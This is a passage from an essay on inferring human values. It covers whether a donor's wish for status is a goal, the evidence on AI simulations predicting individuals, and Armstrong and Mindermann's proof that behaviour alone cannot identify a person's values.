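Reproduction fails Buller's test, since people ignore easy ways to have more children, but status does much better. Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). They defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others, as distinct from power and wealth. They found that people monitor who ranks where, choose groups in which they will rank higher, and react strongly to threats to their standing. People with more status also tend to have better mental and physical health. The pattern held across cultures, ages, genders and personalities, and the desire for status did not seem to be just a by-product of wanting to belong.

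The finding that people choose groups where they will rank higher matters most here, because it shows that people change their behaviour to gain status. The link between status and health is less informative, since healthy people may find it easier to win respect. The review makes it likely that Mara wants status to some degree, as most people do, but it does not show that she gives to the food bank to get it.

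*Going Green to Be Seen*, a 2010 paper by Vladas Griskevicius, Joshua Tybur and Bram Van den Bergh, describes an experiment closer to her case. The researchers used a story to arouse a desire for status, then had participants choose between environmentally friendly products and more luxurious ordinary ones. The story made people more likely to choose the green product when they imagined shopping in public, but not in private. It also had this effect when the green product cost more than the other, but not when it cost less. The goal claim predicts this, since a private or cheap purchase does little to show generosity.

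However, other experiments that use pictures or stories to arouse a motive have replicated badly. In 2015 David Shanks, who had co-written the sceptical review of unconscious influences, and his colleagues tested claims that romantic cues make men spend more conspicuously and take more risks. None of their eight studies, with more than 1,600 participants in total, reproduced the effects. They also found signs of selective publication in the earlier research. Their studies concerned romance, so they don't refute the result about status and green products, but they are a good reason not to rely on it.

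The blog post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* suggests why status became a goal when reproduction did not. An ancestor with a sex drive and a desire for status would have left more descendants than one who tried to calculate how to have the most descendants. But the post also raises the possibility that people apply the word "status" only to the things the inherited drive still responds to, which would make the drive look better aimed than it is.

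### How to tell a goal from a habit or an inherited tendency

Psychologists have a laboratory method for telling goals from habits. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with an injection that caused nausea. Rats with little training pressed the lever less afterwards, even in a test without pellets, so they had been pressing it to get the food. Adams found that rats with long training kept pressing. The method has been harder to apply to people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had failed in five experiments to create habits in people through long training.

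The equivalent test for Mara is to remove the recognition and see whether she still gives. Her anonymous gifts may not be enough to test this, because the printed list might only remind her to give or trigger a habit. The food bank would have to separate the list from the recognition, and Mara would have to know that it had.

| Change | If she has a status goal | If she has only a habit | If she has only an inherited tendency |
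|---|---|---|---|
| The food bank prints the list but shows it only to its auditors | She gives less | She keeps giving, at least until she notices that the thanks have stopped | She keeps giving if the list is enough to trigger the tendency |
| It prints no list, but her friends will hear of each gift | She gives more | Little changes at first | She gives more only if something makes her feel watched |
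| She hears of an unfamiliar way to gain recognition | She tries it | She ignores it | She ignores it unless it includes a familiar cue |

The predictions for an inherited tendency are the least certain, because they depend on what triggers it. Some researchers thought they had found a trigger when people in experiments gave more money to strangers after seeing a picture of eyes. Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined these experiments in two meta-analyses in 2017 and found no overall effect.

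If Mara pursues status in ways she has never tried before, that is the best evidence that status is a goal, because habit cannot explain the behaviour. The new behaviour has to bring her recognition without feeding more people. She may attend a charity dinner with a printed list of patrons because it raises money. But if she prefers a dinner whose costs use up nearly all the proceeds to a plain appeal that would feed more people, the wish to help does not explain her choice.

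The model also has to make its predictions in advance. In *The Futility of Status and Signalling*, a blogger complains that status can explain any behaviour. People who buy luxuries can be described as showing off, and people who don't can be described as showing that they have no need to. A model that would use status to explain Mara's behaviour whether or not she went to the dinner hasn't predicted whether she would go.

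Another difficulty is that Mara might want status only as a means to something else, such as customers for her business. *How do you gain knowledge of other people's terminal values* discusses a proposed test of whether a person seeks status even when it serves none of her other goals. Someone replies there that this is slightly circular, since the observer must already know some of her goals. The test can still be useful if the observer knows some of them well. If Mara sold her business and lost interest in donor lists, that would suggest she had wanted the customers.

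### What each claim means for a value learner

If the goal claim is true, Mara's wish for recognition may belong in her reward function. If only the habit claim or the function claim is true, her sensitivity to publicity belongs in the planner with her other quirks, and an assistant that booked her into charity dinners would be getting her something she does not want. If she gives out of habit when she sees a list, a reminder or a standing transfer would serve her better.

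The function claim is also compatible with her own account. Mara may give because she wants to feed the hungry, even if humans evolved that wish because generous people gained status. A value learner that inferred a present desire for status from this evolutionary history would make the mistake Buller described. It would also wrongly predict that she would look for new sources of recognition.

Treating the pursuit of new routes as the sign of a goal is a normative assumption. An observer could describe the same behaviour as an elaborate mistake, though few people would find that plausible. Even clear evidence that status is one of Mara's goals would not settle whether it is one of her values. Hanson would give status some weight, since he thinks unconscious interests deserve a share. But an addict's craving passes the same test, because he will look for another dealer if his usual one disappears,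 and he still wants to be rid of the craving.

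## Can AI systems predict people better than people predict themselves?

Mara's case assumes a model that predicts her better than her own account does. Existing systems only partly do this. They predict the averages of large groups well and an individual's survey answers fairly well. They are much worse at predicting what an individual does when money is at stake, which is what Mara's assistant would need to know.

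An earlier result suggested that computers were further ahead. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used the Facebook likes of 86,220 volunteers to estimate their scores on a 100-question personality test. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends. The computer needed about ten likes to be more accurate than a colleague and about 300 to be more accurate than a spouse. But the scores came from the volunteers' own answers, so this comparison measured how well the computer and the friends predicted the way volunteers saw themselves. It could not show whether the computer was more accurate than the volunteers. The researchers also checked the estimates and the scores against other facts about the volunteers' lives, and the computer's estimates predicted some of these better.

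### Copying a person from an interview

More ambitiously, researchers can use a language model to simulate a particular person and ask the simulation new questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to politics. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person would.

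The first version of this work became known for the figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that simulations built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own two weeks later, so the figure is not the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations given only demographic facts already reached about 70% on that scale. The revised version uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures.

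| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

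The simulations clearly captured something about individuals on the survey. The accuracy of the best ones was about two-thirds of the way from that of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people matched their own answers. They found some answers that people had given in passing and inferred others. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss at work. Results on the personality test were similar, with a correlation of 0.86 for the best simulations and 0.95 for people's own retest.

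The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how people played the games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Simulations given a two-hour interview about a player's life predicted such choices no better than guessing the average did. Simulations given survey answers tracked the differences between players less closely than simulations given only demographic facts.

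Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how these translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They also suggest that the model made its players too rational, so that they chose closer to the options that earn the most money than real players did. This could make the predictions less accurate whatever the model knew about a person, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games. Its error fell to 0.24, but it did this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

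Some of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They had no commercial reason to want poor results on the games, which makes those results more convincing.

### New questions and whole populations

A larger test by another team gave less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models that stand in for real individuals, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, across 19 preregistered studies (with plans fixed in advance). According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, the average correlation between a person and their twin was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins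 were only modestly more accurate than the underlying language model with no information about the person.

The two teams used different people, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare directly. One likely reason for the gap is that Park and colleagues predicted some answers to the General Social Survey from other answers to the same survey, and someone's view of one government programme is a good clue to her view of another. The twins had to use 500 answers to make predictions about new topics. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, which may explain part of the gap. The twins' task is closer to that of a value learner, which has to predict what a person will do in situations it has no record of.

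Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records. In 400 comparisons from opinion surveys, it got the direction of a difference between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographic facts. Park and colleagues found that their simulations ranked the effects in five psychology experiments by size almost perfectly, but typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of about five. A system like this might correctly predict that publishing donors' names raises donations, but be unable to predict whether it affects Mara.

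### When the person writes the answer key

Even an accurate simulation of this kind might not correct people's mistakes about themselves. Suppose a survey asks Mara how much she cares about recognition. She answers "not at all", and gives the same answer two weeks later. A simulation given a transcript of her talking for two hours about the hungry also answers "not at all", and the researchers score it as correct because it matches her answer. If Mara is wrong about herself, the simulation is wrong in the same way, and the score doesn't show the error.

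Training on more people would not fix this. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but people's reports mostly overstate their own generosity. A model trained on thousands of such reports would learn the same bias.

In principle a simulation could do better, because an interview contains more than claims about motives. Mara might mention that she stopped giving in the year the food bank stopped printing its newsletter, and a model might infer that the newsletter mattered to her. But if the simulation is scored on whether it answers as Mara does, a correct inference lowers its score when her own answer doesn't reflect it. Training the model to match her answers would then discourage it from making such inferences.

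The obvious remedy is to add records of what people do to their self-reports, as Park and colleagues propose. They cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted a person's later behaviour when given a record of her everyday computer use, collected with consent. Such a record can contradict a person's account of herself, which an interview can do only if she unintentionally reveals something.

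### Centaur and the next choice in the laboratory

The largest effort to train a model on behaviour uses choices from psychology experiments. In 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues) introduced Centaur, a further-trained version of Meta's language model Llama. The training data, written out as text, covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins.

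The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had seen and chosen so far, and gave a probability for each possible next choice. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that cognitive scientists had developed for the tasks 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had one to compare.

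Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments unlike those in its training data, though all of these were still laboratory tasks. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third slot machine to a task that had only two in the training data. Centaur adapts to a participant's earlier choices in the same session, but Binz and colleagues say that their data still lack information such as age and personality, which a model would need to capture lasting differences between people.

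Other researchers soon objected that predicting one step at a time is easier than it looks. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a task in which one slot machine pays out more often until, without warning, the other one does. A model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice is right on most turns, because people usually do. If the same model has to play the game alone, it stays on the first machine even after the other starts paying out more often.

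Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play alone, using its own earlier choices as the record. In some runs of the slot-machine task, it never switched after the payouts reversed. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this pattern. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it did worse than a specialised model both at predicting people and at playing like them. The evidence is mixed, because Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on the exploration task and found that it scored about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. For the slot machines, Namazova and colleagues also used choices generated by a simple learning formula instead of choices by real people. But they point out that the original comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers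 usually fit those models to each participant separately.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understands the tasks. They took the four tasks it had done best on and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. Its accuracy fell with every change, so it makes some use of the text. The instruction to press J is a weaker test, because the prompt also included a record of people pressing other keys, and a good predictor should give that record more weight than the instruction.

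### Choices without motives

Pattern-matching matters to a value learner because a tendency to repeat the last choice is almost no evidence of what someone wants, though it would not matter to a company that only wants to forecast the next click. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise criticises the inference from matching people's behaviour to sharing their mental processes. Critics interviewed by Science (2025) noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times, so the process behind its answers has different limits from a human mind.

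An example from Binz and colleagues shows how hard it can be to turn accurate predictions into an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated, with some experts more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

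The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of its two parts, and the new version matched Centaur. They had used Centaur's predictions to find where the rule failed, but they had to find the better explanation themselves. The new version still describes how people weigh ratings, which is part of the planner. The researchers assumed that people wanted the better product.

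Mara's gifts pose the same problem. A tally of her past gifts, named and anonymous, predicts her future ones without including any motive. A model attributes a wish for recognition to her only if it represents that wish and uses it to predict something the tally cannot.

### Motives without choices

Other systems do name motives. Trained coders used to spend a great deal of time scoring people's stories for implicit motives. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) reports that language models can do this 99% faster. According to the paper's supplement, the models reached 0.92 for power, 0.90 for achievement and 0.88 for affiliation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Single human coders in earlier studies averaged 0.75, 0.81 and 0.82.

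Those human figures come from other studies with other stories, so the comparison is not direct. Where earlier studies averaged the scores of several coders, agreement was often close to that of the models. A preprint, *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, also reports accuracy comparable to expert coders, even on translated stories. In *Motivational Computing*, Ring (2026) writes that his own team's model made errors on idioms, metaphors and motives that story writers only hinted at, and he advises researchers to keep checking machine scores by hand.

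These systems predict how a trained coder would score a text. They work on individuals, and human coders are a demanding baseline, but close agreement with the coders is not direct evidence of what the writer will do. If the coding manual wrongly counts a love of good organisation as a wish to control others, an accurate system will reproduce the error. Better scoring also does not remove the noise in the stories.

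So an assistant might find strong signs of a power motive in Mara's writing without knowing whether that motive has anything to do with the food bank. It could test this by checking whether the motive score improves its forecasts of her gifts. The scoring would also need a separate accuracy test on messages to friends, which are a different kind of text from stories about a ship's captain.

### People's forecasts of their own behaviour

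Park and colleagues compared their simulations with people's repeated answers, Peng and colleagues with a language model that knew nothing about the person, and Binz and colleagues with models from cognitive science. None of them used people's forecasts of their own behavior as a baseline. If Mara says in June that she would give to an anonymous appeal, says so again two weeks later and then ignores the appeal when it comes, her answers were consistent but did not predict what she did.

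Epley and Dunning's flower sale shows that people's forecasts of their own behavior can be easy to match. Of their students, 83% said they would buy a daffodil and 43% did. Even if every buyer had said yes beforehand, 40% of the students were wrong, so at most 60% of the forecasts were right. Predicting that nobody would buy would have been right 57% of the time, which beats the students' own forecasts if just two in every hundred bought a daffodil after saying they would not. This rule needs a rough idea of how many people buy, which last year's sale could provide, and it cannot identify who will buy. When people overestimate how well they will behave, a machine can therefore predict their behavior better than they can without knowing anything about them as individuals.

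People judge their own preferences more accurately when their vanity is barely involved, as in the choices between homes or films studied by Morris and colleagues. Participants in that work beat outside observers, but the observers were human, and Morris and colleagues measured accuracy against a statistical model fitted to each person's choices. The result therefore does not show that people know their own preferences better than a model can.

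For Mara, a fair comparison would need forecasts from her, from the model and from a tally of her past gifts, all predicting her responses to the next twenty appeals before the first one arrives. If the new appeals resemble the old ones, the model can hardly beat the tally, and attributing a wish for recognition to her adds nothing. The attribution could help when the food bank starts reading names on the radio, because the tally doesn't cover appeals of that kind.

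Mara should also see the tally before she makes her forecast. Otherwise the model might predict better only because it has a complete record of her gifts while she relies on memory. Even if she then forecast her own behaviour as well as the model did, she could still deny that recognition was the reason for her giving.

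## Does better prediction reveal what a person values?

Suppose the model predicts Mara's response to every new appeal, including those read out on the radio, better than she does. Existing systems are far from this, but even perfect predictions would not be enough to establish what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann) proves that behavior alone does not determine values, because the same behavior can result from different combinations of values and ways of acting on them.

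### A proof that behaviour fits any values

The setup has three parts. The reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The policy, π, gives the action the person takes in every situation she could meet. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. A rational person's planner turns R into the policy that earns the most reward, while a forgetful person's planner turns the same R into a policy with lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if p(R) = π, meaning that together they produce exactly her behaviour.

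Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's full policy π, including what she would do in situations that have never arisen. The observer would therefore learn nothing new from more observation or experiments, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some compatible planner exists. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. If Mara had this planner, then no matter what she wanted, she would give 8 times under her name and 3 times anonymously. Her gifts are therefore compatible with wanting to feed the hungry, wanting them to starve, or having no interest in food at all.

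By the same theorem, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore still find a reward function that fits perfectly, so a perfect fit does not show that the planner was right.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring rewards. Some are harmless, such as being unable to tell whether every reward has been doubled, since doubling leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Others disappear if an observer can watch a rational person in enough different environments. But this method relies on the assumption that the person is rational. If she may be irrational in unknown ways, watching her in more environments may not help.

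### Why simplicity does not help

The planner that ignores its input seems contrived, and a scientist would normally prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore tested whether a preference for simplicity solves the problem. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. The simplest compatible pairs include three that they call degenerate. The table also includes a fourth pair, which reverses a sensible one.

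| Planner | Reward function | As a description of Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces her actual behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, including every appeal she forgets |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |
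| A sensible planner, reversed | A sensible reward function, reversed | She wants the hungry to go unfed and is so bad at it that she feeds them |

The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from Mara's policy π in a few steps. In any compatible pair, applying the planner p to the reward function R gives π, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant, where K is the length of the shortest program. Building a degenerate pair from π also adds only a small constant, so a degenerate pair is never much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

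The reversed planner, −p, treats a reward function as p would treat its opposite, so the reversed pair produces the same policy, −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, recalling digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people has to include these details. Which account seems reasonable also depends on who is judging, since studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour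 differently, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational after hearing an argument.

This part is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but the degenerate pairs need only very basic operations, so the assumption is mild.

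Wants and beliefs are useful for prediction. Someone who knows that a commuter wants to get to work can predict that she will look for a bus when her train is cancelled. A compact model that has to predict behaviour in many situations therefore probably contains something resembling goals, which makes the degenerate pairs less worrying in practice. But the most compact model may not separate a person's goals from her weaknesses where people would.

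### How badly an assistant could do

Mara's assistant has to act on some guess about her values. Its regret is how much worse it does, by her true reward function, than it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest that any assistant could have under any reward function.

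For example, suppose the best course of action scores 10 under some reward function R and the worst scores 0, so the largest possible regret is 10. An assistant that scores 7 has a regret of 3. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the best possible score is 0 and the assistant scores −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. By the theorem, Mara's behaviour alone rules out neither R nor −R.

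The bound is for the worst case, which includes reward functions that nobody would find plausible. Real assistants may do better because their designers build in assumptions about what people are like.

### The missing information

Gorman and Armstrong later put the point in terms of information. They claim that a person's preferences (R) and biases (p) together contain more information than her behaviour (π) does, which they write as H(R, p) > H(π). Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, or equivalently of how much someone would learn by being told the answer.

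A planner p and a reward function R together determine a policy π, but different pairs can produce the same policy. The entropy of the pair is therefore H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π), where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the whole policy is known. Suppose that two accounts both fit everything Mara would ever do, one treating her attraction to recognition as a want and the other as a weakness. If they were equally likely to begin with, even a complete record of her behaviour would leave one bit of uncertainty about which is right.

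The inequality applies to pairs that reproduce the behaviour exactly, including the many details that no list of wants and biases mentions. A rough sketch of someone's character can contain less information than a record of her life, but it will also predict less, and an observer still has to decide which parts of the sketch are wants.

The missing information has to come from normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to the labels on training examples in machine learning. They include the everyday judgements people make about each other. Some assumptions rank a person's preferences, for instance by putting moral values above tastes. Others describe how she would want to be idealised, such as by removing unconscious prejudices, or extend her preferences to situations she has never faced. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too complex to write out by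 hand.

### Three readings of Mara's gifts

Few people would suggest that Mara secretly wants the hungry to starve. But ordinary explanations can also fit the same data. Here are three that all predict 8 named gifts and 3 anonymous ones:

- **Mixed motives:** she values both helping and recognition.
- **Reminder:** she values only helping, and a printed list of donors reminds her to give.
- **Habit:** she values only recognition, and her anonymous gifts are left over from an old routine.

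These readings fit her past behavior equally well but predict different behavior in new conditions. In one test, her phone privately reminds her of each anonymous appeal, and nobody else will know whether she gives. In a second test, the food bank prints donors' names as usual but tells her that a sponsor has already paid for all the food, so her gift will only pay for repainting the office.

| Reading | Named gifts out of 10 | Anonymous gifts out of 10 | Anonymous gifts with a private reminder | Named gifts that feed nobody |
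|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives | 8 | 3 | About 3 | Fewer than 8 |
| Reminder | 8 | 3 | About 8 | Close to 0 |
| Habit | 8 | 3 | About 3 | About 8 |

If the private reminder raises her anonymous gifts from 3 to 8, that strongly favours the reminder reading. Eight gifts in ten appeals are about 200 times as likely if her chance of giving each time is 0.8 as if it is still 0.3. If the number rises only to 5 or 6, forgetfulness probably explains part of the gap and recognition the rest.

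A defender of the mixed-motives reading could say that the reminder made Mara imagine her friends asking about the gift. That claim can be tested too, but the defender can always change the planner again, because the theorem guarantees that some planner will fit every result. An experiment can therefore refute only the combination of a reward function and a particular account of how Mara acts on it.

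### A want or a bias

Now suppose that the private reminder changes nothing and that Mara gives less whenever recognition is unavailable. She also finds new ways to be recognised, which is good evidence that recognition is a goal. The reminder explanation has failed, and recognition clearly influences what she does, but there are still two ways to describe that influence.

Let h be how much an option helps the hungry and r how much recognition it brings, measured on the same scale. In one description, Mara's reward function is h + r and her planner picks the option with the highest reward. In the other, her reward function is h alone, but her planner has a bias that adds r before she chooses. Both descriptions predict that she will always pick the option with the highest h + r, so no test of her behaviour can distinguish them.

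Two descriptions of a person's motives can predict the same choice but lead an assistant to act differently. Suppose a charity dinner scores 2 for helping and 4 for recognition, while a plain appeal scores 5 for helping and 0 for recognition. One description treats recognition as something Mara wants, and the other treats it as a bias. Both predict that she will choose the dinner, by 6 to 5. An assistant using the first description will book the dinner, while one using the second will override her predicted choice and send the money to the plain appeal to correct for the bias.

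Mara might protest about the booking or regret the dinner afterwards, but what she says is part of her behaviour, so a complete policy already includes it. An observer could interpret her regret as a sign that the pull of recognition is a bias, or as what people say when they have been caught enjoying attention. The first interpretation may well be right, but it is a further normative assumption.

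### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, so evidence from inside a person's head might provide what is missing. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

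If Alice wants the money, she may estimate her chances from the cards, conclude that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, and call to win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she may judge from his confidence that he does have the tens, and call to let him win. She wants opposite outcomes in the two cases but takes the same action. Someone who could read the program running in Alice's head could tell which calculation she had made.

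Inspecting a program can reveal Alice's motives only if the reader knows what its parts mean. Armstrong and Mindermann's two versions of Alice have variables with descriptive names, such as one for her cards and one for Bob's behaviour. A brain has no such labels, so someone would have to work out what each part represents. One could also watch Alice play when she already knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people make many normative assumptions when they interpret each other this way.

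Evidence from Mara's brain would still make the reminder reading much less plausible if it showed that the prospect of being named activated the processes that respond to praise, and that these then influenced her decision. It might even reveal a want that never affects behaviour because something always blocks it. But it would not show whether her response to praise belongs in the reward function or the planner. A researcher could narrow the options by adopting a rule, for example that the parts of the brain that count as preferences must change more slowly than beliefs do, but that rule would not come from the brain evidence.

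### Latent preferences in economics

Economists face a similar problem. They traditionally judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but people's choices are often inconsistent. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while others who had been given the mug asked $7.12 to sell it. The difference seems irrational because both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but that does not show which price was the mistake.

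Many behavioural economists try to recover "latent" preferences, the ones someone would act on if they made no errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe several versions of this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that people made when their reasoning was impaired, and use the rest only where the setting doesn't change what people choose.

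Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a numerical method for cases such as when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky options. The doctor fits a model that allows the patient to weigh losses more heavily than gains and to treat probabilities unevenly. She then removes both distortions and chooses according to the remaining preferences. In value learning terms, the distortions are the planner and the remaining preferences are the reward function. The method gives a unique answer because it assumes in advance which features of the patient's choices are errors.

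Infante and colleagues object to that assumption. People choosing between gambles often give more weight to a rise in the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% than to a rise from 10% to 11%. The method treats them as if they held false beliefs about the probabilities, but the experimenters have just told them the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly. The model describes only which gambles people choose, so it gives no evidence that they reasoned badly.

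More broadly, they criticize the approach for picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. So removing Joe's mistakes might not leave any fixed preference to discover.

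Armstrong and Mindermann assume that there is a right answer about what a person values and show that behaviour does not identify it. Infante and colleagues argue, more radically, that in some cases there is no right answer. Thoma (2020) calls the version of this argument in Sugden's later book a powerful critique of what many recent approaches have in common.

They acknowledge that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Almost everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, so it is reasonable to call this a mistake. The assumption is still normative, but hardly anyone disputes it. There is no such agreement about Mara's wish for recognition.

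The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we can look for a person's latent preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets eating cake, we can infer that he really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that Joe weighs things differently depending on where he is. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

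Mara could be in the same position. She might care about recognition at dinner with friends and be embarrassed by that when she is alone with her bank statement. Hausman could reasonably reply that some moments are better for judging than others, and most people would trust a calm moment over a hungry one, but Mara's dinner is not obviously a worse place to judge than her desk. Requiring her preferences to be consistent does not help either, because a person who always wants recognition is as consistent as one who never does, just as someone could consistently value the mug at either price.

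It is also unclear what a recovered preference would be good for. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that satisfying the preferences of a perfectly rational version of someone might leave the actual person cold. He also distinguishes genuine desire, which involves being attracted to something, from behavioural desire, which is only a disposition to act, like that of someone who goes to the dentist but loathes the thought of it. A forecast that Mara will choose the charity dinner can be correct even if she has only a behavioural desire to go. She may go because she loves being thanked or because staying away would be awkward.

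Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for corrected preferences. A doctor who must treat an unconscious patient can adjust the patient's earlier answers to fit a workable model without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An assistant could likewise treat Mara's reward function as a working summary for making decisions, but it should then not tell her that it has found her true motives.

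### What accuracy can exclude

Accurate prediction can rule out specific explanations of how a person's motives lead to her behaviour. Suppose Mara says that donor lists affect her giving only by reminding her to give. If her rate of anonymous giving stays at 3 in 10 when she gets private reminders, her explanation is probably wrong. If she says she gives equally often whoever knows, her record shows otherwise. An assistant has good reason to distrust claims like these when the evidence against them is strong.

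Predictive accuracy cannot rule out a reward function unless someone first limits which planners are possible. People do this routinely. For example, nobody seriously supposes that a person who feeds the hungry is trying to starve them and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, after a few modest assumptions, the rest can be learned from data. They mention a promising method that starts by assuming the person is roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit her systematic errors. But excluding absurd planners does not help with Mara, because liking recognition and being biased towards it are both ordinary explanations of a person's behaviour.

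This is a problem for the accuracy standard, because two models can predict Mara equally well even when recognition is a want in one and a bias in the other. Choosing between them requires an extra rule, such as counting every goal that a person pursues flexibly as one of her values. Anyone who proposes that rule has to defend it on grounds other than accuracy, since rejecting it makes no forecast worse. The same is true of the rule that her own considered approval decides the matter, so the theorem doesn't favor Mara's account over the model's.

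## Should a motive the person rejects count among their values?

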